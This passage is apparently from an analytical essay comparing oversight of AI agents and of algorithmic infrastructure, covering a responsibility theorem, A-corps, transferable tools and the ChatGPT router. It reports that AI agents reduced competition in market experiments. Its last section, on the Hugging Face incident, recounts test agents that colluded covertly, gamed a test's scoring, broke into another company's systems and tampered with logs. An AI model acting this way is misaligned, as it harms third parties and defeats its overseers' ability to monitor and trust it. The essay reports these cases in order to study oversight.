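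In invented examples, a medical advice system has a Λ of 0.175, well below the threshold, and a financial trading system comes close to it at 0.621. The theorem doesn't apply if people review a program's output but the program doesn't respond to them, because there is no loop.

The theorem's definition of an artificial agent is broad enough to include software that follows fixed, hand-written rules. Courier dispatch software would also qualify, because when a courier declines an offer, the software can use that refusal to estimate whether the courier will accept the next one. But Λ might be low for dispatch software, since its operator can look up the estimates behind an offer.

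There are good reasons to doubt the result for any system. Suppose a factory owner leaves a machine unguarded, knowing there is a 5% chance of an injury, and someone gets hurt. By the second requirement, the owner can bear at most 5% of the responsibility, even if nobody else did anything wrong. The fourth requirement says that someone must bear the other 95%, so the requirements conflict even in an ordinary case without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but they conclude this by assuming that everyone's ability to foresee the outcome adds up to at least 100%.

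The limit on foresight is also questionable, because people can foresee a common outcome, such as long waits for couriers every Friday, without knowing much about the software's internal state. One step in the paper's appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the final limit does not.

The formula also makes full responsibility easier to assign as more people get involved, because the threshold rises from two thirds to 0.9 with ten members in the loop. The problem of many hands suggests it should get harder. The third requirement reduces the formula's effect, but only if the minimum share is fairly large.

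Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 computer-generated groups. They acknowledge that this checks whether the formulas are consistent with one another, not whether they describe real systems. They also accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group can bear responsibility collectively. Companies already do this, and a court can order a company to pay without dividing the blame among its staff. The theorem therefore describes, at most, a difficulty in dividing responsibility among individuals, which could arise with an agent, a dispatch engine or a committee.

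### Counting agents

Holding a company responsible requires knowing which company's software acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because an AI agent in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as 18 agents or as one agent running in 18 places.

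Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a person or company, much as banks connect payments to customers. "Thick" identification picks out individual agents that last over time and have stable goals, so that a court could penalise the right one. They think thick identification is necessary because owners can't always control their agents. An agent that stood to lose money or computing power might avoid causing harm even when nobody was watching.

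Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. They expect the AI systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because they could lose their resources by choosing badly. A-corps that did so would run out of money, and those that remained would have consistent goals.

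That last step is an untested prediction. The certificate also works only if an agent uses it, and an agent that connected to a contractor's network without permission would have little reason to identify itself.

Infrastructure seldom raises the counting problem in this form, because people usually know which organisation runs the service. Thick identification of the hospital's ranking formula would serve no purpose, because the formula is fixed and can't respond to a fine, though the hospital can respond by changing it.

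### Which tools transfer

People who oversee agents often rely on identifiers, action logs and permissions. The usual tools for infrastructure are audits, limits on outcomes and fallbacks. Most of these tools are useful for both kinds of system, with some changes.

| Tool | Developed mainly for | Use on the other kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Agents | Record which version produced each decision |
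| Action log | Agents | Useful only if it covers everyone in the pool |
| Permission | Agents | Limited, since a ranking system can only put things in order |
| Audit of patterns | Infrastructure | Works when many agents do similar tasks |
| Limit on outcomes | Infrastructure | Cap the combined effect of a group of agents |
| Fallback | Infrastructure | Necessary once people depend on the agents |

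Permissions alone can fail when there are many agents. If a hospital group runs 500 agents and lets each cancel one operation a day, they could cancel 500 operations in a day without any agent breaking the rule. A shared limit of 20 a day would prevent this, much like a cap on how many accounts a platform's software can close in an hour.

Audits of patterns are useful for the same reason. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents competing in a market reduced competition without being told to. Each agent pursued its assigned goal, and an auditor who examined one agent at a time could have found nothing wrong. Comparing prices across the market would give the auditor a better chance of detecting the problem.

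Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring groups of agents as they run and setting public rules for who may act, what others can observe and which actions are penalized. This is close to system-level oversight of infrastructure. The proposal is theoretical, and the penalties work only if the agents respond to incentives.

Action logs are harder to use for ranking systems than for agents. A log of everything the hospital's agent did for one patient could explain most of what happened to that patient, but a patient's place in a ranking depends on everyone on the list. Saving the whole list means keeping medical information about thousands of people in case one of them asks about their place. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar conflict for agents, whose logs can become a form of surveillance. They suggest giving different people access to different parts of a log, and keeping routine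 records for less time than evidence of an incident.

### The router in ChatGPT

Some systems have features of both kinds. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It also said it continued to train the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

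Many users objected because they had lost the older models they used to choose from, including the popular GPT-4o, and some found the new answers worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had not worked for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back and soon added a menu with automatic, fast and thinking modes.

In September 2025 users complained that ChatGPT was moving emotional or sensitive messages to a different model without notifying them. OpenAI replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that users could find out which model was in use by asking ChatGPT. In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on the free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model.

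ChatGPT has a persona that users can question, but the router is a separate program. Asking the chatbot why it gave a short answer may produce a plausible reply that has nothing to do with the routing decision. Users can judge the answer they get but can't see what the other model would have written. Only OpenAI could see the overall routing pattern. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% after the launch.

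On most of the six questions, then, the router belongs with infrastructure, even though people use it through an assistant. It is unusually easy to replace because users can choose a model themselves. The menu gave them some control but did not explain any routing decision. Anyone checking whether the router gave some groups worse answers would need OpenAI's records or would have to send the same questions to both models.

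### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

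The agents' records let the investigators reconstruct the agents' apparent aims as well as their actions. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. Some agents didn't take part. A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the written reasoning of one that declined because it considered another agent's activity malicious.

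A ranking system's records could show that a post scored 0.8 and rose to the top, but they wouldn't include a plan, a discussion of the plan or an objection to it. However, an investigator could usually rerun the calculation and get the same result, whereas an agent may act differently each time it receives the same task.

Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so investigators can't assume that such logs are complete. A model's written account of its reasons may also be inaccurate. The LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access, and said that AI companies should allow investigators the kind of independence that transport accident investigators have.

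Even a complete set of messages would not explain why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an investigation should include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have unintentionally reinforced the behaviour. Investigators need training records to determine whether it did, just as they would to determine whether a recommender's training had favoured changes in its users.

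The records also did little to help anyone notice the harm. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the agents' messages back to 7 May, two months before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not recognise it as the work of its own agents. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. Four days later OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

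During those days, the victim knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, which is a thin identification problem. Once OpenAI accepted responsibility, nobody had to decide whether the 1,200 agents were 1,200 separate actors. Stopping the tests would not have interrupted any public service, so the usual argument against halting infrastructure didn't apply.

An automatic count of messages between agents, a tool borrowed from infrastructure, might have raised the alarm sooner. Agents in separate test environments should exchange no messages, so any count above zero would have been a warning, even if nobody had read the messages. The count would have had to run where the agents couldn't alter it, and someone would have needed the authority to stop the test when it rose.
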